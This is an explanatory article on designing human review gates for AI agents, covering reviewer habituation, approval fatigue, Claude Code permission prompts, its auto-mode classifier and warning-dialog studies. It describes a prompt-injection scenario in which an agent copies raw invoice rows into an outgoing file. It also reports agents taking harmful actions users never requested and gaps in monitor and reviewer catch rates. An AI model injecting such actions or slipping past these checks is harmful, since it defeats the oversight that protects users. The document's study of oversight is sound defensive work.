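# Designing human review gates that require real engagement instead of one-click approval

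## What a review gate is and why approval becomes a habit

A review gate is a point in a process where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects a proposed action or decision. Examples include the second signature on a large payment and an editor's sign-off before a newspaper goes to print. This person, the reviewer, may be a professional, an employee with a queue to clear, or the user of a program.

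Gates have become common in software because of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many steps, such as searching an inbox, writing files or sending messages for the user. Before a step with outside consequences, the agent typically pauses and asks the user for permission. Engineers call this arrangement a "human in the loop". In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe policymakers, developers and companies converging on it for different reasons, whether to prevent harm, uphold ethical priorities or comply with the law. They argue that a person's presence at the gate does not make the review reliable. The reviewer can click to approve a step, and the approval is logged, even if nobody has examined it.

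### The parts of a gate

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. Midway, the agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection), and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The user then sees a prompt to approve sending report.csv to the auditor. The user has already permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the only thing wrong with the request is where the file's contents came from.

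Whether a gate catches this depends on five design choices: what triggers it, what the reviewer sees, what the reviewer must do, who reviews and under what conditions, and what happens after each answer.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help run scientific workflows, and it gives a working example of rules that trigger a review gate. By default, the agent can read logs and documentation and edit files inside the user's own workflow and data directories without approval. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always needs approval, because a stray write to a configuration file could change the agent's own permissions. Every workflow submission also needs approval. A similar rule for the invoice errand would stop the agent before it sent any attachment. That is the right moment to stop it, but the rule would also stop it for every harmless attachment that week.

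At that moment, the reviewer usually sees a short description of the pending action. Hossain and colleagues argue that a reviewer needs to know what the user originally allowed, what exactly is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. The conventional prompt covers only part of what is about to happen. A complete log in time order covers all three, but the reviewer has to piece them together.

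Most prompts then ask for a click. A designer can instead ask for substantive input, such as a reason, an answer or an edit that bears on the case. For the invoice file, the gate might ask for one line on what the attachment contains, which an honest reviewer cannot write without opening it. A reviewer who can edit can also replace the rows with totals, whereas a yes-or-no gate makes her choose between approving a bad action and leaving the task unfinished.

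The reviewer could be the user who set the restriction, who remembers it best but also wants the job done. A colleague in finance would recognise raw invoice rows at a glance, but may have eighty other requests to get through before lunch. Neither is obviously the better choice, and the reviewer's time, workload and whether they gain from approving probably matter as much as who they are.

The last choice, what an approval or rejection does, gets the least attention. An approval should release only the action the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues cite work showing that the action an agent executes can differ from the one a user approved, and their own design checks again if the details change after review. A rejection must also have an effect. If the agent tries another route to the same transfer, or the same prompt returns a minute later, reviewers learn that rejecting takes more effort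 than approving.

### Why reviewers stop examining

Several mechanisms end in the same empty click, and they call for different repairs.

Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. After forty identical prompts and no bad outcome, a reviewer hardly registers the forty-first as a question and clicks it away. This can happen without fatigue or trust. People also click through consent dialogs that resemble familiar boilerplate, and experiments with security warnings have measured the decline in response.

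Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to approval requests as their number grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates it with two guards, programs that decide which of an agent's actions go to a human. Guard A sends its reviewer five requests, and the reviewer reads each one carefully. Guard B sends so many that by the three-hundredth harmless request its reviewer is primed to keep clicking, and a malicious action late in the sequence gets approved. Guard B has the worse outcome even though it sends more actions for review. The example is only an illustration, and the paper's results come from modelling rather than human reviewers, so these numbers don't show how many requests people can review before their attention fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem across an organisation as "oversight saturation", in which agents act faster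 than people can review. This condition can persist unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past review.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can affect a reviewer who is paying attention. In the invoice case, the reviewer opens the file, sees rows where totals should be, and assumes the agent must have had a reason, so fewer prompts would not help her.

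Anchoring occurs when a reviewer sees the machine's recommendation first and starts from it. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes people fixing on the system's answer and only then gathering information to agree or disagree with it, which turns their check into a search for confirmation. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) explains the effect as a change in how much evidence an analyst considers enough. Recommendations shift that threshold, whereas support built around hypotheses leaves it about where it is for people without AI help. Some designers therefore have reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the machine's.

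A reviewer can also fail because she does not know enough about what is happening. Endsley's model divides situation awareness into perceiving the situation, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. At the invoice prompt, the reviewer first has to notice that report.csv holds raw rows. She then has to understand that the user wanted to keep those rows in-house, and foresee that they can't be taken back once the message is sent to the auditor. Slides from a 2021 National Academies event sort the failures of people who supervise automation in the same way. When perception fails, people look less at the process and miss the fault, or do what the automation recommends without checking its data. When understanding fails, they step in wrongly, too late or not at all.

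Endsley summarizes some thirty years of research as showing that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to have the critical information and be able to take over. Overseers also judge their own awareness poorly, so asking reviewers whether they are paying attention is a weak check. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between objective measures of people's awareness and their own estimates of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers that Endsley cites, 46% believed that the autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported growing more complacent.

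This problem predates AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks, observes that designers who try to eliminate the human operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, along with monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has only been monitoring may take over as a novice, just when something unusual has gone wrong and the plant needs more skill than average. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no sound basis for judging its decisions, which is why Bainbridge calls the monitor's task impossible. She rejects the classic remedy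 of making operators keep a log, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." People can fill in a box marked "reason for approval" just as inattentively. A review gate does ease the half-hour problem, since it prompts the reviewer at the moment of decision, but it does not improve the skill and knowledge the reviewer brings to that decision.

### What an approval rate leaves out

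Suppose 1,000 requests reach a gate and 10 of them are harmful. Reviewer A rejects those 10 and, out of caution, 20 harmless ones. Reviewer B rejects 30 at random, which catches 0.3 harmful requests on average. Both approve 97% of requests, so their approval rates don't show which reviewer catches the harmful ones. Yet the approval rate is the figure that makers of coding agents can most easily pull from their logs.

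Two separate rates distinguish them. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful or forbidden proposals that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of acceptable proposals that they approve.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved, of 1,000 | 970 | 970 |
| Harmful requests approved, of 10 | 0 | 9.7 |
| Good requests approved, of 990 | 970 | 960.3 |
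| Unsafe approval rate | 0% | 97% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 98% | 97% |

The two rates have to be reported together, as Hossain and colleagues do, because a reviewer can bring the unsafe approval rate to zero by rejecting everything. Accuracy alone can also mislead. Reviewer A decides correctly 980 times in 1,000, while somebody who approves every request unread is right 990 times. When harmful requests are this rare, approval is nearly always the correct answer. The habit must form in large part because reviewers almost never lose anything by skipping the reading.

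A single number for how well a reviewer tells the two kinds of request apart comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, bring the theory to human oversight, treating it as the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. The number is d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between a hit rate and a false alarm rate after a conversion:

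$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) is 0 and Z(0.98) is about 2.05. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, but only in cases where the person at first disagreed with the AI. Applied to a gate, this makes the hit rate the legitimate approval rate and the false alarm rate the unsafe approval rate. Other researchers count rejecting a bad proposal as the hit, which gives the same answer because Z(1 − p) = −Z(p).

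Reviewer B's rates are both 0.97, so her d′ is zero, which means she cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Reviewer A's unsafe approval rate is exactly 0, and the formula doesn't work there because Z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is to replace a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) does this for people sorting images of hazardous and safe scenes. With ten harmful requests, the replacement rate is 0.05, and reviewer A's d′ is 2.05 − (−1.64), or about 3.7. If reviewer A had approved one of the ten, d′ would be about 3.3, so the decimals mean little with this few harmful cases. The standard calculation also assumes that reviewers' impressions of how suspicious a request looks follow bell curves with the same spread for good and bad requests.

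Signal detection theory separates d′, which measures how well a reviewer distinguishes good requests from harmful ones, from the criterion, which is how suspicious the reviewer must be to reject a request. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, points out that an overseer's accuracy can change because it sees the difference better or because it has become more suspicious, and that the two have opposite implications for design. Suppose a reviewer approves half of the harmful requests and 98% of the good ones, for a d′ of about 2.05. After a frightening memo, she rejects far more requests, and her unsafe approval rate falls to 15%. If the memo has made her stricter without changing her d′, her legitimate approval rate has dropped to about 85%, and she now blocks roughly 150 of every 1,000 good requests instead of 20. A new gate design that cuts unsafe approvals may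 also have only made reviewers stricter, and only the legitimate approval rate can show whether it has.

All of this requires knowing which ten requests were harmful. Researchers know because they write the requests, but the operator of a live gate knows only if someone plants known errors among the requests or reviews past decisions.

### An inventory of remedies, and the argument behind it

In the same 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues list a broad range of ideas for keeping reviewers engaged and sort them into six groups.

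| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view before seeing the agent's; choosing whether and when to see the AI's output; questions such as what evidence would change the reviewer's mind; explicit verification before a consequential step |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of a whole unit of work at once; automatic checks of whatever needs no judgement |
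| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review time, rates of disagreement and requests for more information; planting known errors; auditing past decisions |
| Training | Regular practice of the task without AI; learning which errors to expect; learning to notice one's own flagging attention |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks; rotation between tasks; shifts that spread long reviews over several people |
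| Role design | Reviewers with the relevant expertise; separation of reviewers from those who benefit from approval; no volume targets that punish scrutiny |

This position paper collects proposals from research on automation, psychology and interface design and adds a few of its own. It tests none of them, so a mechanism's inclusion in the table is not evidence that it works. Nor does the paper claim to offer a "definitive taxonomy". It does acknowledge some drawbacks. Behavioural monitoring is workplace surveillance, and an employer can use the data for performance evaluation. Monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who knows that quick approvals raise a flag can wait ten seconds and then click. Early evidence also suggests that users may dislike the designs that reduce overreliance,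 the acceptance of wrong AI outputs.

The groups can work against each other. Friction makes each request more laborious, so a gate that fires three hundred times a day and requires a written reason each time will probably collect three hundred pasted reasons. Decision design has to reduce the number of requests first. Mitchell and colleagues do advise combining mechanisms, and they note that breaks, rotations, planted errors and audits keep working as the reviewer's judgement declines, because they do not depend on that judgement in the moment.

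The paper's central claim is that people's ability to oversee AI systems will decline, because "oversight degrades the overseer". The more work people hand to an AI system, the fewer chances they have to look for evidence, weigh alternatives and practise the underlying task. As those abilities fade, reviewers fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that fluent prose is accurate or that code is correct because it passes its tests. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop, which could arise without any developer intending it. Developers often train and evaluate systems on signals from users, including approvals. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on those approvals favours confident, skimmable summaries, which make the next review even less thorough.

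Bainbridge's and Endsley's work supports the general pattern well, at least for industrial plants, cockpits and cars. For AI agents, the paper relies on developers' own accounts of drifting attention, a review of how over-reliance on AI dialogue systems affects students, and an early brain-recording (EEG) study of people writing essays with a language model. Writing an essay with AI help is quite different from approving an agent's actions. So far, there is more evidence that heavy use of AI erodes skill than that the act of reviewing does.

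Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that these effects are real but modest and will pass. People learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, the objection goes, and they will learn the same about agents, so designs based on today's findings would address only a transitional period. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise, and that following a multi-step plan as it runs is far harder than judging a document. They cite the growing number of self-reports and the EEG study. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents' capabilities are changing faster than research on their cognitive effects can follow, and some of the improvements worsen the failures that reviewers have to catch.

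The first of these replies is the strongest, and it can be taken further than it is in the paper. People adapt when they find out they were wrong. Someone who trusts a bad search result often discovers the mistake on reading the page. But the reviewer who approved sending report.csv to the auditor sees a delivery confirmation, and unless somebody later opens the file and complains, she concludes that approving was fine.

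## Permission prompts in a coding agent

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs shell commands, which can do anything from running a test to deleting a database. Until August 2026, sessions started by default in what Anthropic now calls Manual mode. In this mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. The user sees the pending command, approves or rejects it, and can turn off further prompts of the same kind.

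Wang, Li and Tian (2026) note in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that a single request, such as reorganising a program's login code, can set off dozens of permission prompts. They found approval during the task in 15 of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems they examined.

### What users do with the prompts

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single command.

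Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most of the commands are probably safe. The rate alone can't show whether they do. The four-point rise is also ambiguous, because a better agent proposes fewer commands worth rejecting. The comparison with plans is imperfect too, because a user who wants a plan changed can either edit its text or reject it with "No, keep planning" and tell the agent what to change. Many of the 39% are probably revisions requested through that option. Still, a user has to read a plan to revise it, but can approve a command without reading it.

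Settings files show that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Some 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as practically equivalent. Nearly everyone who wrote a rule therefore left few commands that would trigger a prompt. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses the prompts almost entirely. These users decided that the prompts were not worth having, rather than gradually ceasing to pay attention to them.

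Surveys by outside researchers have found similar results. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, most of them Claude Code users, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading files containing passwords or other sensitive data to 36% for using the internet and connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were nearly as likely as the others to approve some actions without close review (61% against 67%), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

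Developers who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who had not (70% versus 43%). The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so more warnings about danger seem unlikely to help. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line displays of what changed, were more careful with four of the riskier types of action. These findings are based on self-reports from a sample that does not represent developers in general, and the researchers discarded 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished implausibly fast.

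Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn toolmakers against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. A program that learned what to approve from a tired user's clicks would make the habit of approving permanent.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Logs and surveys don't show what people do when a dangerous command arrives, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

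Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation and approval fatigue would both produce a decline like this. The evidence would be stronger if the timing of the dangerous prompt had been randomized, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it was. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late group may contain a higher share of careless testers. The 17% matters as much as the 5%, because even early in a session, testers approved about five of every six dangerous commands. Fewer prompts alone would not have made them good reviewers. They may have already formed the habit over years of clicking through other programs' dialogs.

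Anthropic ran the same commands through the classifier behind auto mode, a setting in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), and its block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers approved harmless commands, so nobody can calculate their d′, which measures how well a reviewer tells good requests from bad. If they approved harmless commands 97% of the time, the rate at which Claude Code's users approve prompts in general, their d′ would be about 1.88 − 1.10, or 0.8, which is only a little better than guessing.

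### What the person adds to the classifier

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and people caught 6 of those. Having a person review every command as well, and blocking any that either the person or the classifier flagged, would have raised the number stopped from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%).

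In general, if a filter catches a share *c* of the bad requests, and a reviewer catches a share *r* of the ones the filter misses, then

$$\text{combined catch rate} = c + (1-c)\,r = 0.890 + 0.110 \times 0.052 \approx 0.896$$

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so *r* here is 5.2% rather than their overall rate of 13.6%. At the overall rate, they would have caught about 16, which is what we would expect if people and the classifier made mistakes independently. Commands that got past the classifier tended to get past people as well, perhaps because they looked the most ordinary. A designer who assumes that two checks fail independently will overestimate what the second one adds.

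A gain of half a percentage point might still be worth having where one bad command could wipe out a company's records. But it requires a prompt at every step, and the prompts seem to wear the reviewer down. To add much to a filter this strong, a reviewer has to be good at the specific cases the filter gets wrong. A reviewer who caught half of those would bring the total to about 94.5%.

These calculations assume that either the person or the classifier can stop a command. If the person can overrule the classifier, the concern is the 800 commands in the table that testers approved, out of the 937 that the classifier blocked. People would presumably look more carefully at a prompt that showed the classifier's objection, but Anthropic did not test such prompts.

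### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic studied its own product and published the results to support a change that it was making anyway. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving a command. Some may have reasoned that a dangerous command in somebody else's test environment would hurt nobody. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. It's hard to say which effect is larger, so the 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of how often developers protect their own machines.

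The setting also removed a real user's main advantage. The March account in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test on 52 dangerous actions that the agent had attempted in employees' actual sessions. The classifier let through about nine of them (17%), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history.

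The user knows whether she meant that, but a classifier has to infer it. Wang and colleagues base much of their case for keeping people involved on this point, arguing that intentions start with the person and that instructions express them imprecisely. Unlike testers who had no project of their own, a real user has this knowledge, but it helps only if she reads the prompt.

The experiment compared a classifier with an ordinary yes-or-no prompt, which displays a command and leaves the user to work out its consequences. It showed that this prompt is a poor gate, but did not test how people would do with a gate that asked for substantive input or explained what the command would change.

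Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use, and had a model grade how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Level 7 on the ten-point severity scale means damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harmful actions at level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

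This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production infrastructure, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts that Anthropic published. If many users do the same, manual sessions offer more opportunities for serious damage, which explains part of the gap. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, and the account of these figures doesn't mention a human grader.

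### Asking less often

Anthropic has responded by cutting the number of prompts, starting with sandboxing in October 2025. A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system enforces. In Claude Code's version, the agent can change files only in chosen directories and connect only to approved servers. Commands within those limits run without a prompt, and the user gets one when the agent tries to cross them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that this cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. The remaining prompts would each concern something out of the ordinary.

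The 84% figure measures interruptions, not accidents avoided. Anthropic concedes that the sandbox must be configured for each new capability and that any task requiring wider network access breaks the isolation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that the company still argues that safety depends more on fixed limits around the agent than on prompts or the model's restraint.

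Auto mode goes further by letting software make the remaining decisions. It allows read-only actions and most edits inside the project, which the developer can inspect and undo later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, which sees the user's messages and the pending action but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic thinks a persuasive explanation could sway the decision. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the second stage reduced the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On the 52 dangerous actions, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%.

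Anthropic thus accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions. The two stages together also distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones better than the fast stage alone, with d′ rising from about 2.9 to 3.6 on these figures. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 52 dangerous cases.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code use, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. But auto mode also nudges the agent to carry on without asking clarifying questions, as Anthropic's documentation acknowledges, and those questions give users another chance to notice that the work is heading the wrong way.

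Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to sort actions by risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a general pattern in which fixed rules block the worst actions and allow the harmless ones, and a person decides the rest, based on reversibility and potential damage. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, gives specific tiers. Read-only operations run without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which can mean several reviewers or confirmation through a separate channel. If nobody answers in time, the usual fallback is to block the action.

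AWS would allow a reviewer to approve a routine operation once for all future cases, but only for a specific command or resource, never by wildcard. This would forbid the interpreter rules that 43% of Claude Code's users had written. AWS's second tier calls for a reviewer for each low-risk change, but nearly every edit in a coding session is a low-risk change, so this would bring back the stream of prompts that the tiers are meant to prevent. Whether the tiers reduce prompts therefore depends on where the lines between them fall, and AWS cites no measurements that would help to place them.

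AWS and Anthropic also disagree about how to do the sorting. AWS wants fixed rules to have the final word, because hostile text in a request could mislead a language model into rating it low-risk. Anthropic withholds web pages, file contents and other tool results from its classifier for much the same reason, but still lets a model decide. The argument for a model is that fixed rules can't judge purpose. As Wang and colleagues point out, whether it is safe to delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how the user works, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture.

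Users can also approve a whole plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent studies the project and proposes changes, and in most sessions it can't edit the code until the user accepts. Users can rewrite the plan in a text editor before accepting it, then choose whether to review each edit or let auto mode take over, so one considered decision can replace dozens of quick ones. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage more with plans, possibly because a plan is about what they want rather than how a command works. But Anthropic hasn't published a figure for how many harmful plans users approve, and a sound plan can still lead to a dangerous command.

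One experiment gives reason to doubt that rarer prompts get closer attention. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes 113 participants who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some were asked to approve each action as it came, some had an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules in advance that set categories of consequence to "allow", "ask" or "never". The rule-writers saw fewer prompts about actions that overstepped the task, yet they approved more of those actions than the other groups did. Their rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, although only the difference from case-by-case human approval was statistically reliable.

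The choices about private data suggest why. Every private-data action in the simulated day was an overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any legitimate action. Of 35 participants, 23 chose "ask", 10 chose "never" and 2 chose "allow". Choosing "ask" only postpones the decision to a prompt that the same person will probably approve, even though it feels cautious.

### The change of default

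Auto mode began in March 2026 on Team plans, where an administrator had to enable it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, except where an administrator had fixed another setting. On October 22, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on those plans the next week. By November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode for terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 onwards. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

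Anthropic still uses permission prompts in Duet, an agent it previewed in October for handling messages and errands while the user is away. Duet asks before it makes payments, deletes information or sends potentially sensitive messages. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) adds that payments need approval every time, and that some actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even if the user would approve them. A separate automated check compares each action with what the user wanted. Anthropic told users it would keep adjusting how often Duet asks, to limit approval fatigue.

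For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves. This sends the most dangerous decisions back to the kind of prompt that 86% of the testers got wrong. The advice makes sense if people who deliberately switch to manual review for one risky job read more carefully than people who get prompts all day. Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, seems to work that way, and he told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens." Anthropic has not published a catch rate for reviewers like him.

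## Security warnings that ask for more than a click

Long before coding agents existed, computers showed people yes-or-no prompts about whether to install a program, trust a website or let an app use the microphone. These warnings are the longest-studied one-click gates. Researchers have measured how quickly people stop reading them and tested dialogs that require more than a click.

### How quickly people stop looking

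Brain imaging and eye tracking can show habituation directly, which approval logs can't. When a person sees the same picture again, the visual areas of the brain respond less, and the eyes rest on fewer points. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues reported a large drop in visual processing after only the second exposure to a warning, and further drops after that.

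*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance et al., 2018) tracked the decline in attention to warnings over a working week. On five consecutive days, fifteen people lay in a brain scanner and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each shown four times a day among pictures of ordinary software. The average number of places their eyes rested on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the average fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or about 0.76 over three repeats. A night away from the warnings restored 0.37, about half of that loss, so people started the next day a little lower. The brain scans showed no significant recovery on the fifth day.

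Half of these warnings were polymorphic, meaning their appearance changed between showings: they added a symbol, turned red, jiggled or zoomed. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, an earlier brain-imaging study of 25 people, had found that people habituate less to such warnings than to fixed ones. Over the five days, attention to the polymorphic warnings again declined more slowly, but it recovered no more overnight than attention to the fixed ones.

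Less attention may not lead to worse decisions, so Vance et al. also ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students. Each weekday, the students chose and installed three Android apps from an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had already passed a quiz on four permissions they had to refuse, such as permission to delete their photos or charge purchases to their credit card.

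At the start, students approved 13% of the apps that requested one of the four. By the end, this unsafe approval rate had risen to 45% among students whose warning always looked the same and 24% among those whose warning kept changing. Students saw fewer than five warnings a day, or about 71 in all. A busy user of a coding agent could see that many in an afternoon.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the warnings were false alarms. Vance et al. concede this, but installing a risky app was harmless in both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them. Their analysis covers only the risky warnings, so it doesn't show whether the changing design made students more observant or just more suspicious of every app.

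People can also be habituated to a warning they have never seen. *The Fog of Warnings*, which describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings, even when people can consciously tell the two apart. The effect was weaker when the warnings looked different from notifications or people had to respond to them differently. This supports the guess that Anthropic's testers brought the habit from other programs.

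### Directing attention to the key field

A reviewer needs to notice the one detail that makes a request dangerous. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to review three online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, where they claimed that the site needed a Microsoft browser plug-in and displayed an imitation of the Windows installation dialog. The dialog listed the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. Each of the 2,277 people who reached the dialog saw it once.

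The researchers varied how the dialog drew attention to the publisher's name. Some versions disabled the install option for a few seconds, or until the person had interacted with the name. People could always cancel immediately, so only the risky choice took extra time or effort.

| Dialog | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from Microsoft | Could later identify "Miicr0s0ft" |
|---|---|---|---|
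| Plain | 61% | 63% | 37% |
| Second pop-up asking the person to look at the name | 55% | 68% | 34% |
| Name in yellow on black | 39% | 65% | 46% |
| Moving highlight, then a wait (5 seconds in all) | 31% | 60% | 53% |
| Moving highlight, then the name appears letter by letter | 34% | 64% | 49% |
| Person swipes the pointer across the name | 36% | 56% | 47% |
| Person types the name | 32% | 60% | 61% |

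With the plain dialog, people installed software from the impostor almost as often as from Microsoft, giving a d′ of about 0.1. Typing raised it to about 0.7. Each group had roughly 90 people, so the small differences between the better designs could be due to chance, and swiping on its own was not reliably better than the plain dialog. The second pop-up did little, which suggests that adding another "Are you sure?" may not prevent careless clicks.

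The last column shows how many people had taken in the name, based on a question after the task. Typing the name worked best. Of the people who installed the impostor's software, 23 of the 31 who had typed the false name could identify it afterwards, compared with only 9 of the 53 who had used the plain dialog. Those 23 had therefore read the name and gone ahead anyway. In pilot tests, people who did this often said that their antivirus software would protect them. In terms of Endsley's model of situation awareness, they had perceived the detail without understanding what it meant.

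### Four kinds of friction

A timed delay is the easiest friction to build, but the evidence for it is the most ambiguous. The five-second delay did well in the first experiment, but it was combined with a highlight that moved towards the publisher's name, so the highlight may explain much of the result. A second experiment, in which a game requested access to the person's computer, tested the delay more directly by doubling it.

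| Dialog | Granted access to all files | Granted access to a website cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and 5-second wait | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and 10-second wait | 19% | 24% |
| Typing the permission | 7% | 23% |

The ten-second wait cut dangerous approvals by more than half, which would look like a success if nobody had measured the harmless ones. Those fell just as much, and d′ stayed at about 0.2. People apparently gave up waiting, whatever the request said. With only about 35 people in each group that had to wait, the exact rates are uncertain, but Bravo-Lillo and colleagues also concluded that the extra five seconds added nothing useful. A delay gives people time to read without giving them a reason to. (A 30-second wait before AI advice appears is a different design, because people can use that time to work on the problem themselves.)

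Changing the dialog's appearance slows habituation and takes the user almost no time. It makes the dialog noticeable again, but it doesn't direct anyone to the detail that matters or require them to read it. It suits a gate whose reviewers know what to look for but have stopped looking, like the students with their list of four forbidden permissions.

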